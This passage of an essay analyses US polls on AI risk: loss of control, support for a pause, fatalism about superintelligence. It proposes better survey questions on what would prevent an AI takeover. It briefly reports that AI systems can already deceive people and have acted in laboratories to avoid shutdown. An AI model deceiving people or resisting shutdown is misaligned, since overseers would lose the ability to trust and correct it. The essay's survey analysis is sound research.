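The institute's two other statements about control are no easier to interpret. On one, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Because the statement combines two claims, we can't tell how many respondents accepted the risk and how many just thought Congress should do something. On the other, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. People could agree with this whether they expect such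 a demonstration next year or, like Roman Yampolskiy, think it will never come.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey came closer to testing whether people understand why an off switch might fail. Its knowledge test listed things an AI might do and asked whether AI can already do each one, will be able to within a certain number of years, or never will. Just under half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and even fewer knew that AI systems can already act to avoid being shut down. Many Americans who want an off switch may therefore be assuming that an AI wouldn't resist being turned off.

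The test's scoring is rather harsh, though. Someone who thought AI would resist shutdown within two or three years was marked wrong, but might be just as worried as someone who was marked right. Knowing that a model has tried to avoid shutdown in a laboratory also isn't enough to judge whether it would succeed outside one. To connect this knowledge with demand for a switch, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both. The two surveys were more than eight months apart, and one covered all adults while the other covered likely voters.

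### How many are fatalists?

The totals in the Politico poll allow one firm conclusion about how fear and remedies go together. If 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% didn't. Even if every one of those 37% had chosen a pause, they would account for only 37 of the 48 points of support for it. The other 11 points must come from people who saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 11% of Americans held both views:

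63% + 48% − 100% = 11%

This is a minimum, and the true figure is probably much higher. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 30% (0.63 × 0.48), and worried people are presumably more likely than others to want a pause. It could be as high as 48% if everyone who wanted a pause also saw at least a moderate risk. At least 15% (63 − 48) saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause. They may have wanted development to continue or been unsure.

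The same method can't be used to work out how many of the 17% who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity wanted a pause. They could all have been among the 48% who chose a pause, or all among the more than half who didn't. The results by party show that near-certainty alone doesn't determine whether people want a pause. Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, yet 44% of the Trump voters and 58% of the Harris voters wanted a pause.

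Even a full breakdown of the 17% wouldn't show how many are fatalists. A respondent who was almost certain of doom and chose a pause may have meant that doom is almost certain unless people pause, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view. Another may have thought a pause would only delay doom by a few years. Among those who wanted AI to continue, one might have thought that nothing can prevent doom, so people may as well enjoy the benefits until then. Another might just have ticked the most dramatic answer.

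Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also recalled *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added. "It's going to evolve." He was talking about his own lack of influence, not a government's, as were many people in the British survey of 2019, although he sounded like a fatalist.

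The poll for The Argument offers another possible sign of fatalism. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without naming it. Jain sums this up as voters who "don't care". That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27). Among everyone else the figure was about 5% (4 ÷ 73), so expecting extinction made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as a priority. These voters may be indifferent, but they would also have little reason to use one of their two choices on AI if they thought no politician could prevent the catastrophe, or if they expected it in the distant future and had to pay the rent this month. The pollster could have separated these groups by asking why they left AI out.

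Fatalism about whether superintelligence will be built is easier to find. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and 23% expected either technical limits or governments to prevent it. Yet 64% thought that developers should either never build it or first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe. At least 31% (67 + 64 − 100) therefore expected somebody to develop superhuman AI and objected to building it without that confirmation. Some of them may expect developers to make it safe first, so they aren't necessarily resigned to a catastrophe.

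Only 15% of the people who scored high on knowledge of AI's abilities expected anything to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31% of the low scorers, although the high scorers were more likely to object to it. These answers are forecasts, and a person can think that governments are able to stop superintelligence but won't. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) rightly presents the results as a demand for action, but many of the people making that demand don't expect it to be met.

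### What to ask instead

The polls show which remedies people support but not which they think would be enough, so they give only indirect evidence of where the public falls on the scale from easy shutdown to fatalism. Field asked experts whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, but none of the polls asked the public, so support for position 1 is unknown. The demand for an off switch resembles position 2 but is compatible with every position. The preference for standards over a ban leans towards position 3, and the wish for a slower pace towards position 4. The clearest support for position 5 is the 30% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, though some of them may object to it for reasons other than catastrophe, such as jobs. No result shows how many people hold position 6.

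Two polls provide some indirect evidence that fatalism is rare. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. They would have little reason to complain that companies do too little if they thought nothing companies did could help. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But both results are mostly about lesser harms, and someone might expect standards to stop fraud and cyberattacks while having no hope of controlling a superintelligence.

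A pollster could measure preventability directly with a question like this:

*Some companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Which of these is the least that would be enough to keep such AI from wiping out humanity or permanently taking control away from people?*

- *Switching the AI off if it misbehaves*
- *Building in a reliable off switch beforehand*
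- *Ordinary engineering and government regulation*
- *A very large safety effort and slower development*
- *Not building such AI at all*
- *Nothing would be enough*
- *Such AI would pose no danger of this kind*
- *Not sure*

The words "the least that would be enough" matter most, because without them people could choose every precaution they like. The answer about no danger keeps sceptics from being counted among those who trust an off switch. Half the respondents should see the first six answers in reverse order, since people often favour answers near the top of a list.

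A second question should ask how likely governments and companies are to do what the respondent chose. Someone who thinks a treaty would work but expects no country to sign it is pessimistic about politics. Good news about a treaty could change that person's outlook, but it would give someone who chose "nothing would be enough" no reason to react.

The pollster could also ask for the probability of catastrophe twice, once if companies carry on as now and once if the major powers agreed to a halt and enforced it. Two people might both answer 60% to the first question, while one answers 5% to the second and the other 55%. The person who answers 5% thinks a halt would remove nearly all the danger, and the other thinks it would hardly help, but they might well have chosen the same answer in the Politico poll. Most people are unsure what number to give for an event like this, so the gap between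 each person's two answers would be more informative than either answer alone.
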